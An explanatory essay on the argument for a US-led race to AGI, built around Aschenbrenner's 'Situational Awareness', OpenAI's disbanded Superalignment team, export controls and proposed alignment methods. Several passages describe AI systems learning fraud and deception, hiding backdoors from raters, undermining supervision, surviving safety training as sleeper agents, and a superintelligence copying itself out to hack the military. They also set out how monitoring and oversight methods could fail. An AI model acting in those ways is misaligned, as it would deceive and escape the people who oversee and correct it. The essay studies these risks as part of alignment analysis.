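# The case for a democratic lead in AGI and its assumption that superalignment can be solved

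## The terms of the argument and where it came from

The case for a democratic lead in artificial intelligence holds that the United States and its allies must build AI far more capable than people before China and other authoritarian states do. Its supporters expect that someone will soon build such AI, and that whoever has it first will gain a very large military and economic advantage. Several people who ran or had worked at the leading American AI laboratories made this case in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a US government project to build such systems and argued for one. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente". The position draws on claims about China, war and treaties, but it also depends on the technical question of whether researchers can learn in time to control machines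 much smarter than themselves.

### AGI, superintelligence and the step between them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. The Center for AI Safety explains that the term refers to breadth of performance. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each outperform people in only one domain, so neither is an AGI. Aschenbrenner's own example is the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do that work by 2027, in a passage that Axios quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*.

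Superintelligence, sometimes shortened to ASI, is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote of "ultraintelligence" in the 1960s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later replaced Good's word with "superintelligence", as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts. Writers differ on how far above people such an AI must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets the bar very high. A superintelligence must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field, who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report's bar for AGI is lower than the usual one, at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks.

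An executive order of September 2026 told US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that scores loan applications would qualify. None of the arguments from 2024 uses "superintelligence" in that sense.

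Aschenbrenner expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. Once AI systems can do AI research, a laboratory can run millions of them at once. Their discoveries produce better AI systems, which make further discoveries faster, a process called the intelligence explosion. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that automated research could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one. That would raise "effective compute" by a factor of 100,000 or more. Effective compute is a measure that includes gains from better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so a method that gets the same result with a third of the computation triples it.

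The size of that jump is an ordinary extrapolation. Genewein and colleagues put recent algorithmic gains at about threefold a year, which over ten years compounds to a factor of roughly 59,000, close to five orders of magnitude. The bolder claim is that this progress could happen in a single year. Aschenbrenner compares the result to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, added to systems that already match expert researchers. He considers several possible constraints, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and judges none of them decisive.

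An explosion of this kind might not need new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a version in which AI systems improve only the software that runs on existing hardware, so the pace of chip factories does not limit it. Forecasts differ so much because of the mathematics of the feedback loop. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows at a constant rate, so d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. If more capable systems also speed up their own improvement, the rate rises with *x*; in a simple case d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Real systems do not reach infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before that point, but they say the level at which this would happen to automated AI research is unknown.

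### Alignment and the limit of human feedback

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives the example of a model that developers train, by trial and error over long tasks, to run a business and make money. Because fraud and deception sometimes make money, the model may well learn both. Alignment here means adding side-constraints, such as not lying and not breaking the law. Aschenbrenner sets aside whose values an AI system should have. Developers first need a way to instill whatever behavior they choose, and they do not have one for very powerful systems.

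Developers had a method for steering the AI systems of the early 2020s, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first stage of training, a language model has learned to continue text, and it tends to answer a question with something resembling a random page from the internet. In RLHF, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the well-rated kind more likely and the badly rated kind less likely. Because people cannot score every answer, developers usually train a second model to imitate the raters. After enough rounds, the language model follows instructions and refuses when someone asks how to make a biological weapon. Aschenbrenner credits this method with the success of ChatGPT.

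Everything the model learns about right and wrong in this procedure comes from the raters' judgment, so the procedure weakens when raters can't judge the model's work. Suppose a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, and a developer asks a rater whether the code contains a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker. The rater can't tell, so the training has no sound rating to act on, and if the rater guesses, the training may reward a backdoor. Milder forms of this problem had appeared by 2024. Aschenbrenner notes that a few years earlier laboratories had paid raters a few dollars, whereas the hardest science questions now required experts at about $100 an hour.

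Superalignment is the alignment of AI systems much smarter than the people who must supervise them. *Situational Awareness* compares those people to first graders supervising people with doctorates. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that the company's existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence because humans would not be able to supervise it reliably. A footnote named two more assumptions that might fail: that a model which behaves well in training will also behave well in use, and that a model cannot detect and undermine its supervision during training.

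If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, people may lose control of it, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. Some failures are less serious, such as an automated researcher falsifying an experimental result, because its developers can still find out, switch it off and retrain it. Aschenbrenner's example of loss of control is a superintelligence that copies itself out of its developer's computers and starts hacking the military. He also imagines it happening more slowly, as armed forces come to depend on AI systems that at some point exclude people from decisions. He does not think loss of control is likely enough to call himself a "doomer", and writes that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the greatest danger from AI. But he expects the intelligence explosion to leave very little time for finding mistakes, because within a year developers could go from systems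 that RLHF handles well to systems on which it fails completely.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

An OpenAI team popularized the word "superalignment." OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The announcement lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor.

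The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher instead of aligning a superintelligence directly. This AI system, of roughly human ability, would run on vast amounts of computing power and work out how to align its more capable successors. Since the first automated researcher would have to be trustworthy, the team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate its work, and to search automatically for problems in its behavior and internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The team would count itself successful only if its evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and acknowledged that the effort might fail.

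The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. OpenAI had reportedly already fired Aschenbrenner (Fortune, 2024). On leaving, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled for computing power.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised share. They said OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for more capacity. One said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant a fifth of the total each year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Most said the shortages were worst after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, tried and failed to remove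 Sam Altman as chief executive, though one said the problems had existed from the beginning. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

The team published one set of experiments, in December 2023, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The team never ran its larger plan at the intended scale, so its breakup is poor evidence on whether the problem can be solved, and better evidence on how a company in a commercial race treats a promise to spend on alignment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by describing an approach that relied more on testing the models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. Later in 2024 OpenAI set up a "mission alignment" team to promote the company's stated mission. It has since disbanded that team too, according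 to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

### Chip controls and the essays of 2024

By then the US government was already trying to hold China back in AI. In October 2022 the Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The stated purpose was to keep the technology from foreign military use, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO 2024). *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States first blocked the chips, then the tools China would need to make its own chips, then the components it would need to make its own tools. Aschenbrenner thought the controls "incredibly prescient" but insufficient, because he expected China to produce adequate chips itself and to steal the American laboratories' methods.

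The policy has continued since. On November 16, 2026, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using American chips in data centers abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licenses for sales to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. Two days later, news broke that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had stopped selling them to China even though Washington permitted some sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

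The essays that turned this policy into an argument about superintelligence appeared within six months of one another. Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a few weeks after the Superalignment team broke up. Axios noted at the time that he had a stake in the argument because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and that most experts did not share his view that AGI would grow out of existing language models. In July, Altman argued in the *Washington Post* for a coalition led by the United States. Amodei proposed the entente in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to reach AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

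### The argument in six premises

These authors differ in tone and in what they would have governments do. The reasoning they have in common, which Aschenbrenner sets out most fully, comes down to six premises:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever holds it first a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. An authoritarian rival, above all China, is able to get there too.
3. Democracies would be safer holders of such power than authoritarian states.
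4. No treaty to slow down or stop would hold, because each side could gain too much by breaking it.
5. A side that is well ahead can spend part of its lead on safety.
6. Researchers can solve alignment within the time that the lead provides.

The first four premises make up a case for racing and winning. The last two are meant to make winning safe, and Aschenbrenner puts numbers on them in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He considers a lead of about two years healthy, while one of two months leaves "no margin at all for safety". Using the lead might mean pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or moving a large share of computing power from making systems more capable to aligning them.

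The sixth premise therefore compares the lead with the delay that alignment would require beyond the fastest possible schedule. If alignment takes an extra six months, a country two years ahead can accept the delay and still finish a year and a half before its rival. If it takes an extra three years, the same country has to choose between building a superintelligence it cannot control and letting its rival catch up.

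## Aschenbrenner's case for a US government AGI project

A longer lead makes that choice less likely, and Aschenbrenner (2024) argues in *Situational Awareness* that only a government can secure one. His proposed program, "The Project", would put the leading American laboratories under the direction of the US national security state. He makes the geopolitical case in *The Free World Must Prevail* and describes the program in the next chapter, *IV. The Project*. Dubach (2026) observes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts converge on a single decisive event, a contest over whether liberal democracy or the Chinese Communist Party survives. Much of the case therefore depends on how decisive the first superintelligence would be.

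### A lead of one to three years

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had time to dig in, so an attacker would normally need three to five times as many soldiers. The US-led coalition had about the same number or fewer. It won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

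Aschenbrenner treats a lead of "a year or two or three" as comparable to one of 20 or 30 years because he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each calendar year would bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a side two or three years ahead would have roughly the coalition's advantage over Iraq. It would also have more of everything, because he thinks that once AI systems solve robotics, economic growth could reach tens of percent a year and robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

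Aschenbrenner believes the military advantage from superintelligence would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers on land. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could sneak across the border and sabotage the weapons before launch, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he adds, a lead of months could be enough, even before those factories exist. The leading side might shut down its rival's forces by hacking, threaten every enemy leader with a small drone swarm, or design a pathogen and withhold the cure.

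Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological gap can decide a conventional war, but not that it can overcome a nuclear deterrent, because Iraq had none. His other example is Iran's missile attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted a reported 99% of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through and could destroy three cities. A strike on a nuclear arsenal has to work almost perfectly, and this part of the argument depends on weapons that nobody had built when he wrote. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he argues that a decisive advantage would not require "godlike" advances.

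### How China could catch up

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought China was well behind. He ranked its best language models with those of second-tier American laboratories, and noted that one had almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2. But he expected the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what AGI meant for national power. He thought China could then catch up by building more than the United States and stealing the technology it lacked.

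American export controls made chips the obvious obstacle to building more. China could already make chips with a 7-nanometer process, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's version offered perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of a comparable Nvidia chip. Aschenbrenner thought China could afford the difference. Manufacturing the logic chip accounts for under 5% of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center, so tripling that manufacturing cost would make the whole data center about 6% more expensive at most. He was less sure how many such chips China could produce.

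Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The largest training cluster, the linked chips used to train one model, might draw 100 gigawatts by 2030. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be over 20% of US electricity production (Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*). China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, while American capacity had hardly grown.

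Aschenbrenner was more concerned about theft. He expected American laboratories to have a lead in algorithms worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but only if they kept their methods secret. A spy could steal those methods or a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion at once, and might finish first if they took fewer precautions than the Americans. *Situational Awareness* rejects the objection that stolen methods are useless without practical know-how. It argues that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs, and that a researcher could explain the rest, such as the model's design and the right way to scale it up, in an hour-long call.

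Aschenbrenner had some evidence that theft was easy. He told Patel that Google DeepMind had rated its own security at level zero, on a scale where level four would withstand a state. US prosecutors had also charged a man who took important AI code from Google to China. The man got it past the company's monitoring, Aschenbrenner said, by pasting it into Apple's note-taking app and exporting it as a PDF. He predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), published a year later, China had "almost certainly" penetrated all of the leading American laboratories.

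Patel asked whether secrecy would help for long, since Chinese researchers might soon find the missing methods themselves. Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, as several did with the light bulb. Aschenbrenner replied that "two years makes all the difference." When Patel doubted that the gap would be that long, Aschenbrenner said it would be if the laboratories locked down their secrets, so two years is his estimate of the lead under good security. He thought the laboratories would probably not provide that security on their current course.

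### Why a dictator's rule could become permanent

Aschenbrenner argues that a Chinese victory would be worse than an ordinary defeat because it might be irreversible. Dictators have always needed other people to enforce their rule, and those people can refuse, defect or stage a coup. He imagines a ruler with millions of robotic police and soldiers who always obey, and loyal AI systems that watch every citizen and detect lies almost perfectly. In the interview he adds that a reformer such as Mikhail Gorbachev would never rise in such a system, because the regime would detect his doubts and remove him. If the ruler also had a decisive military advantage, no foreign country could intervene.

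Patel suggested that Chinese AI researchers, many of whom have studied or worked with Westerners, might refuse to hand such power to Xi Jinping. Aschenbrenner doubted they would have a say. He said that in both countries, automation would soon take away AI researchers' influence over their employers and leave a few leaders in charge of very large numbers of AI systems.

Aschenbrenner favors democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a society that can keep correcting its mistakes. His argument does not depend on Western values being superior. He says he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends and that it might behave responsibly, but he cites its mass detention of Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, its censorship and surveillance at home, and its threat to take Taiwan by force.

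A permanent dictatorship of this kind would require a solution to alignment. A robot army keeps a ruler in power only if it reliably does what the ruler wants, so a regime that won the race without solving alignment would face loss of control like anyone else. The danger is also not limited to Chinese rulers. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power, and he places his hope in the American constitutional tradition.

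### Treaties and the problem of breakout

Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope that the dangers of the race will lead the United States and China to agree to slow down or stop. He argues that governments would take the risks of superintelligence seriously only once they believed it was near, and by then they would also believe that a country months behind could stay behind forever. Each would be tempted to break any agreement and would expect the other to do the same. He calls this breakout, which means secretly or suddenly leaving an arms agreement to gain an advantage before others can respond.

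A footnote in *Situational Awareness* argues that arms agreements are stable when cheating gains little. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals substantially in the 1980s, but each kept thousands of weapons. If one had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it in return, and a smaller country with a few bombs could not have overpowered either. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, because the first country to rebuild some would dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner thinks rapid technological change also makes agreements unstable, since a crash program can quickly put a cheater far ahead. He cites a paper on the arms limits that followed the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as evidence that disarmament in such periods can make matters worse. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a lead of months in AI is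 decisive.

An agreement is stable when the parties can discover a violation and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Even slow inspections would be enough if such a lead takes ten years to build, but if it takes three months, inspectors would have to find the secret program, and governments would have to act, within that time. The footnote covers how much a cheater could gain but not how fast inspectors could find one. The largest clusters would be hard to hide, since Aschenbrenner forecasts that they would use as much power as several states. Their purpose would be easier to disguise because, as he told Patel, it is difficult to tell whether a data center is training a new model or serving customers with an existing one.

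Aschenbrenner limits the argument to a tight race and to the early period around superintelligence, and he says the odds of a good enough treaty "seem slim", not that one is impossible. At the end of the essay, he more firmly rejects a pause by the United States alone, arguing that America must lead and so "can't simply 'pause'". He calls his position "AGI realism" and places it between two groups. He thinks the "doomers" saw the dangers early but ignore the authoritarian threat when they ask for an indefinite pause. The accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, in his view deny the risks by denying that real AGI is coming.

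### The deal after victory

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer its rivals an international agreement, but only once it is clear that the United States will win the race. He expects them to accept because they would know they could not catch up. The offer would also give them a reason not to attempt sabotage or a last-ditch attack.

*Situational Awareness* bases its proposed arrangement with other countries on nuclear-age precedents: Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad; the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American-led coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them or interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own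 superintelligence projects, accept safety rules for the AI systems they use, and restrict uses that could serve as weapons. American military power would ultimately enforce the arrangement, as Aschenbrenner says it did with nuclear weapons.

Patel asked what would happen if the United Arab Emirates, which was then courting American AI companies, rejected such terms and demanded the newest models. Aschenbrenner answered that the UAE could not compete alone, because it had money but no leading laboratory and was subject to the export controls. He would let it buy AI products and run older models, but would not let American companies build their largest clusters there. If a government seized a quarter of the coalition's computing power, he reasoned, the coalition's advantage would be only three to one.

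This deal avoids the breakout problem because the United States would already be too far ahead for China to overtake it by cheating. But if a short lead is as decisive as Aschenbrenner says, China couldn't punish the United States for breaking its promise after the deal was signed. He has to assume that Chinese leaders would accept a guarantee they couldn't enforce rather than make a desperate attempt to stop the American project while they still could.

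The offer also assumes that the United States will have solved alignment by the time it makes the offer. The government could share the benefits of a superintelligence, and keep a promise not to attack anyone with it, only if the system did what the government wanted. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to solve alignment, largely by using early AI systems to align later ones. The main purpose of the lead is to give them more time if the work goes slowly.

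### Why a government, and in what form

Security is Aschenbrenner's most important reason for a state project, and he writes that it is nearly sufficient on its own. *Situational Awareness* predicts that stealing American model weights will become the top priority of China's intelligence service, and he doubts that a private company could stop the theft. Protecting the weights would require physical defense of the data centers and extreme vetting and constant monitoring of the researchers. They would work in rooms built for classified material and have less freedom to leave their jobs. He thinks only a government can do all this.

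He also does not trust companies to make the decisions that the intelligence explosion would force on them. In one of his examples, alignment tests on a new system give ambiguous results, and the developers consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A startup competing with others would probably carry on, and slowing down would require all the Western laboratories to agree. He thinks regulation suits slower progress, while handling the intelligence explosion would be "more like fighting a war". He admits he is not confident a government would handle it well.

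Aschenbrenner also argues that a company's chief executive should not command what would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world. He adds that the United States would need the project to pool the West's scientists and chips, defend its data centers, build defenses against new weapons, and enforce the nonproliferation regime.

Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the laboratories to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, although he does not rule out the army employing AI researchers. The laboratories might "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) enter a joint venture with the large cloud-computing companies and the government. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and the Senate would confirm the senior officials. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the most dangerous period, the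 companies would sell civilian applications, while the government kept the military ones.

Aschenbrenner proposes that allies join the project as partners. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret 1943 pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would bring DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would bring a broader industrial base. He thinks the allies would also act as a check on how the United States used its power.

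Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, once AI systems had frightened officials, perhaps by hacking critical infrastructure. He expected the government project to begin by 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion to be underway by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

### The inevitable project and the sane one

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive: "In a few years, The Project will be on." He calls himself a believer in the private sector who would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in technology, and he says he changed his mind about AGI after working at a laboratory. He expects the project because he thinks governments tend to ignore a threat until it is close and then react on a vast scale. In March 2020, within weeks of dismissing Covid, the United States shut down and Congress appropriated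 more than 10% of GDP.

Aschenbrenner also recommends a government project, writing that of the available options "The Project is the only sane one". His forecast that the government will take over AGI does not support this recommendation, since Washington might take over and handle it badly, or stay out when it ought to step in. The forecast can be tested by watching what the government does, but testing the recommendation requires comparing a government project with private companies, regulation and treaties. He argues mostly against those alternatives and leaves open how the project would work. He writes that hardly anyone has studied its organization or its checks and balances, and he considers its competence perhaps the most important unknown.

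Aschenbrenner argues that if the project is coming anyway, it had better come early, because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and merge them before the intelligence explosion starts. This is reasonable if people can influence when the project happens but not whether it does. *Against Aschenbrenner* disputes that the outcome is beyond influence. It calls his account "performative", meaning that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps to produce the dangerous world he describes. It draws on work by Nathan Sears (2023), who attributes the failure to eliminate existential threats in the twentieth century to governments that treated them as matters of national defense rather than as threats to humanity as a whole. Aschenbrenner can hardly deny that such writing has effects, since he hopes to bring the project forward by two years. It is harder to say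 whether it could also cause or prevent the race, because governments had their own reasons to compete over AI, and the American chip controls came before his essay.

### Early objections about timing and China

Two months after the essay appeared, the national security site Lawfare published a detailed criticism of its timetable, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024). Kannegieter accepted that AGI might come but thought 2027 was far too early. He argued that language models match patterns in their training data and cannot reason about new situations. GPT-4 never reached 10% accuracy in arithmetic with numbers of five digits or more. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, the best model scored 43%, while the average person scored 84%. He also argued that good training data might run out by about 2028, and that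 models make things up, which would ruin the work of an automated researcher that built each result on the last.

The ARC evidence is out of date. In December 2024, four months after the article, the test's organizers reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% with limited computing power and 87.5% with much more. These scores undercut the claim that models cannot solve problems they have not seen before, but they do not show that AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, which Aschenbrenner forecast for 2027. In 2026, Small Wars Journal called the timeline predictions of *Situational Awareness* "remarkably accurate" so far, and noted that critics had raised the same objections about bottlenecks in 2024.

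Kannegieter's second objection does not depend on when AGI arrives. He warned that leaders who believe a contest for national survival will end within a few years can justify almost anything, and he pointed to the red scares and to the domino theory that took the United States into Vietnam. If AGI is a decade away, researchers have ten more years to work on alignment, and nationalizing laboratories or excluding foreign scientists would waste talent. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, gave the precautionary reply that an unlikely but dangerous outcome may still deserve attention. That is a good reason to take measures that would do little harm if the forecast were wrong. Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, thought some of the proposals for better laboratory security looked like "low hanging fruit", and they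 would be worth having whenever AGI arrived. Merging the laboratories and putting the economy on a war footing would do far more harm if the forecast were wrong, so precaution alone does not justify them.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that China would build more than the United States has fared worse. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States had about ten times as much computing power by late 2025, and the gap was growing. American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and China had nothing comparable. This weakens the case for alarm but helps the rest of his argument, because a country with ten times the computing power has a better chance of a lead large enough to use part of it for safety work.

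The lead in models is less secure, for a reason Aschenbrenner did not foresee. *Situational Awareness* predicted that the leading laboratories would stop publishing their methods and that open models would fall a couple of years behind. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post written partly with AI, grades eight of his major predictions and calls this one the clearest miss. It adds that the miss matters to the essay's central geopolitical argument. Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download, so they have stayed close to the frontier without any known theft of American weights.

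In early 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case OpenAI's. Vetting staff and guarding data centers would not prevent distillation, because it requires only the outputs that American companies sell to their customers. A government project could prevent it by keeping its best models off the market, but it would then give up the revenue that Aschenbrenner expected to help pay for the largest clusters.

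## How Aschenbrenner expects superalignment to be solved

Keeping models and methods secret might preserve an American lead, but the extra time from that lead makes AI safer only if researchers know how to use it. In the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner doubts that anyone will find a single method for aligning a vast superintelligence, and expects researchers to "muddle through" in two stages. People would first use several partial methods to align AI systems somewhat smarter than themselves. Those systems would then do the research needed to align much smarter ones.

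The plan resembles that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted its first automated researcher to have roughly human ability. Aschenbrenner thinks aligning a human-level system would not be enough, because AI systems have uneven abilities. An AI system can replace a human researcher only when it matches people at the part of the job it does worst, which might be planning or coordinating with others. By then it will probably be far better than people at mathematics and programming.

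He still thinks these systems would be much easier to align than superintelligence. They would be built much like the models of 2024, and the gap in intelligence between them and their supervisors would be smaller. He compares the supervisors to a smart high-school student, rather than a first grader, supervising someone with a doctorate.

### Methods for the first stage

Aschenbrenner expects some help from the fact that judging work is usually easier than producing it. He needs months or years to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good, though catching fraud might take longer. Developers could therefore keep using RLHF for a while if they gave teams of experts plenty of time to rate each answer. This advantage disappears when the model is too far ahead of its evaluators. He notes that GPT-2, or even GPT-3, could not reliably have detected a malicious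 GPT-4.

AI assistants could help people check more than they can alone, an approach known as scalable oversight. Someone reading a million lines of code will probably miss a bug, but if a second model, trained to criticize code, flags line 394,894, the reader only has to examine that line. Aschenbrenner expects this to help with "quantitatively" superhuman systems, which produce more than people can check but only things they could understand. He is less hopeful about "qualitatively" superhuman systems. If a model invented quantum physics and its supervisor knew only Newtonian physics, pointing to the right line would not help much. He told Patel that AI systems would reach this level "pretty quickly".

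Even when people can understand the code, the method may favor the system being inspected. In an online discussion of OpenAI's announcement, one commenter asked whether a smart system could sneak malicious code past a motivated supervisor with a similarly smart AI assistant. The system would need to hide only one flaw, while the supervisor and the assistant would have to find every serious one.

For problems that people cannot check even with help, Aschenbrenner relies on generalization, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new cases. Developers would reward honesty on easy questions and hope that the model was also honest on hard ones. He is encouraged that RLHF on English answers alone also improves a model's behavior in French and Spanish. He also argues that a superhuman model should already know when it is breaking the law. Training would then only have to bring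 out a concept the model already has, and weak supervision might be enough for that.

Aschenbrenner helped introduce this line of research at OpenAI, in experiments where a small model supervised a larger one, and he admits he may be biased toward it. The larger model performed better than its supervisor but did not reach its own full ability. He also wants a science that can predict when generalization will fail. Developers would need one because they could not find failures on the hardest problems by checking the answers.

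Interpretability research looks for evidence of deception inside the model. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the whole network. Aschenbrenner fears that doing this for superhuman systems may be as intractable as reverse-engineering the human brain. Partial success would also be hard to interpret, because a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent truth might actually represent what human raters want to hear.

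He is more optimistic about "top-down" methods, which look for one kind of information without explaining everything else. Researchers used one such method, ROME, to find where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and edit it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. Another, CCS, finds a "truth direction" inside a model without anyone labeling statements as true or false. It relies on consistency, such as that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Aschenbrenner thinks such work could produce an AI lie detector. But he worries that most of these techniques depend either on correct labels, which only a supervisor smarter than the model could supply, or on the model generalizing well.

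Developers may also be able to read a model's reasoning directly. Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and Aschenbrenner thinks the first AGIs may do the same. A plan to deceive people might then appear in plain English. This works only if the text stays legible and faithful to the model's real reasoning. Further training could make the text unreadable to people, and models sometimes invent a justification after reaching an answer. He thinks simple measurements and fixes could preserve both properties for longer, though not in every case, and he calls this research "criminally underrated". He would be very surprised if a superintelligence still reasoned in English, because more efficient ways of reasoning surely exist.

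Throughout this stage, developers would attack their own systems so that every kind of failure appeared in the laboratory before it did in use. They could give a model a backdoor or a bad goal and see whether their safety training removed it. In early experiments with such "sleeper agents", the hidden behavior could survive safety training. Aschenbrenner also wants tests of whether a model is fully honest and whether it has long-term goals, and red lines such as requiring that its reasoning always remain legible and faithful.

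Using several methods makes sense when a system is only somewhat smarter than people, because a lie that gets past the raters may still show up in the chain of thought. The methods would give less protection against a much smarter system, because expert ratings and AI assistance would both fail if people couldn't understand a problem even after it was pointed out. If the system also no longer reasoned in English, developers would be left mainly with generalization and with interpretability techniques that often depend on generalization.

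### Letting AI systems do the rest

Aschenbrenner expects developers to rely on AI researchers to align a vast superintelligence. The systems that emerge from the intelligence explosion may have unfamiliar designs and be harder to align than those of 2024. But if the first stage has worked, developers will also have millions of trustworthy AI researchers smarter than the best human ones, and can assign many of them to alignment.

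In the second stage, Aschenbrenner wants "extremely high confidence" before each tenfold increase in effective compute that the alignment methods will work at the next level. He thinks leaders should eventually treat approving a new generation of models as seriously as launching a military operation. An intelligence explosion of the size he forecasts would take five such increases. If each had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all five would is 77%. At 99% each, it would be 95%.

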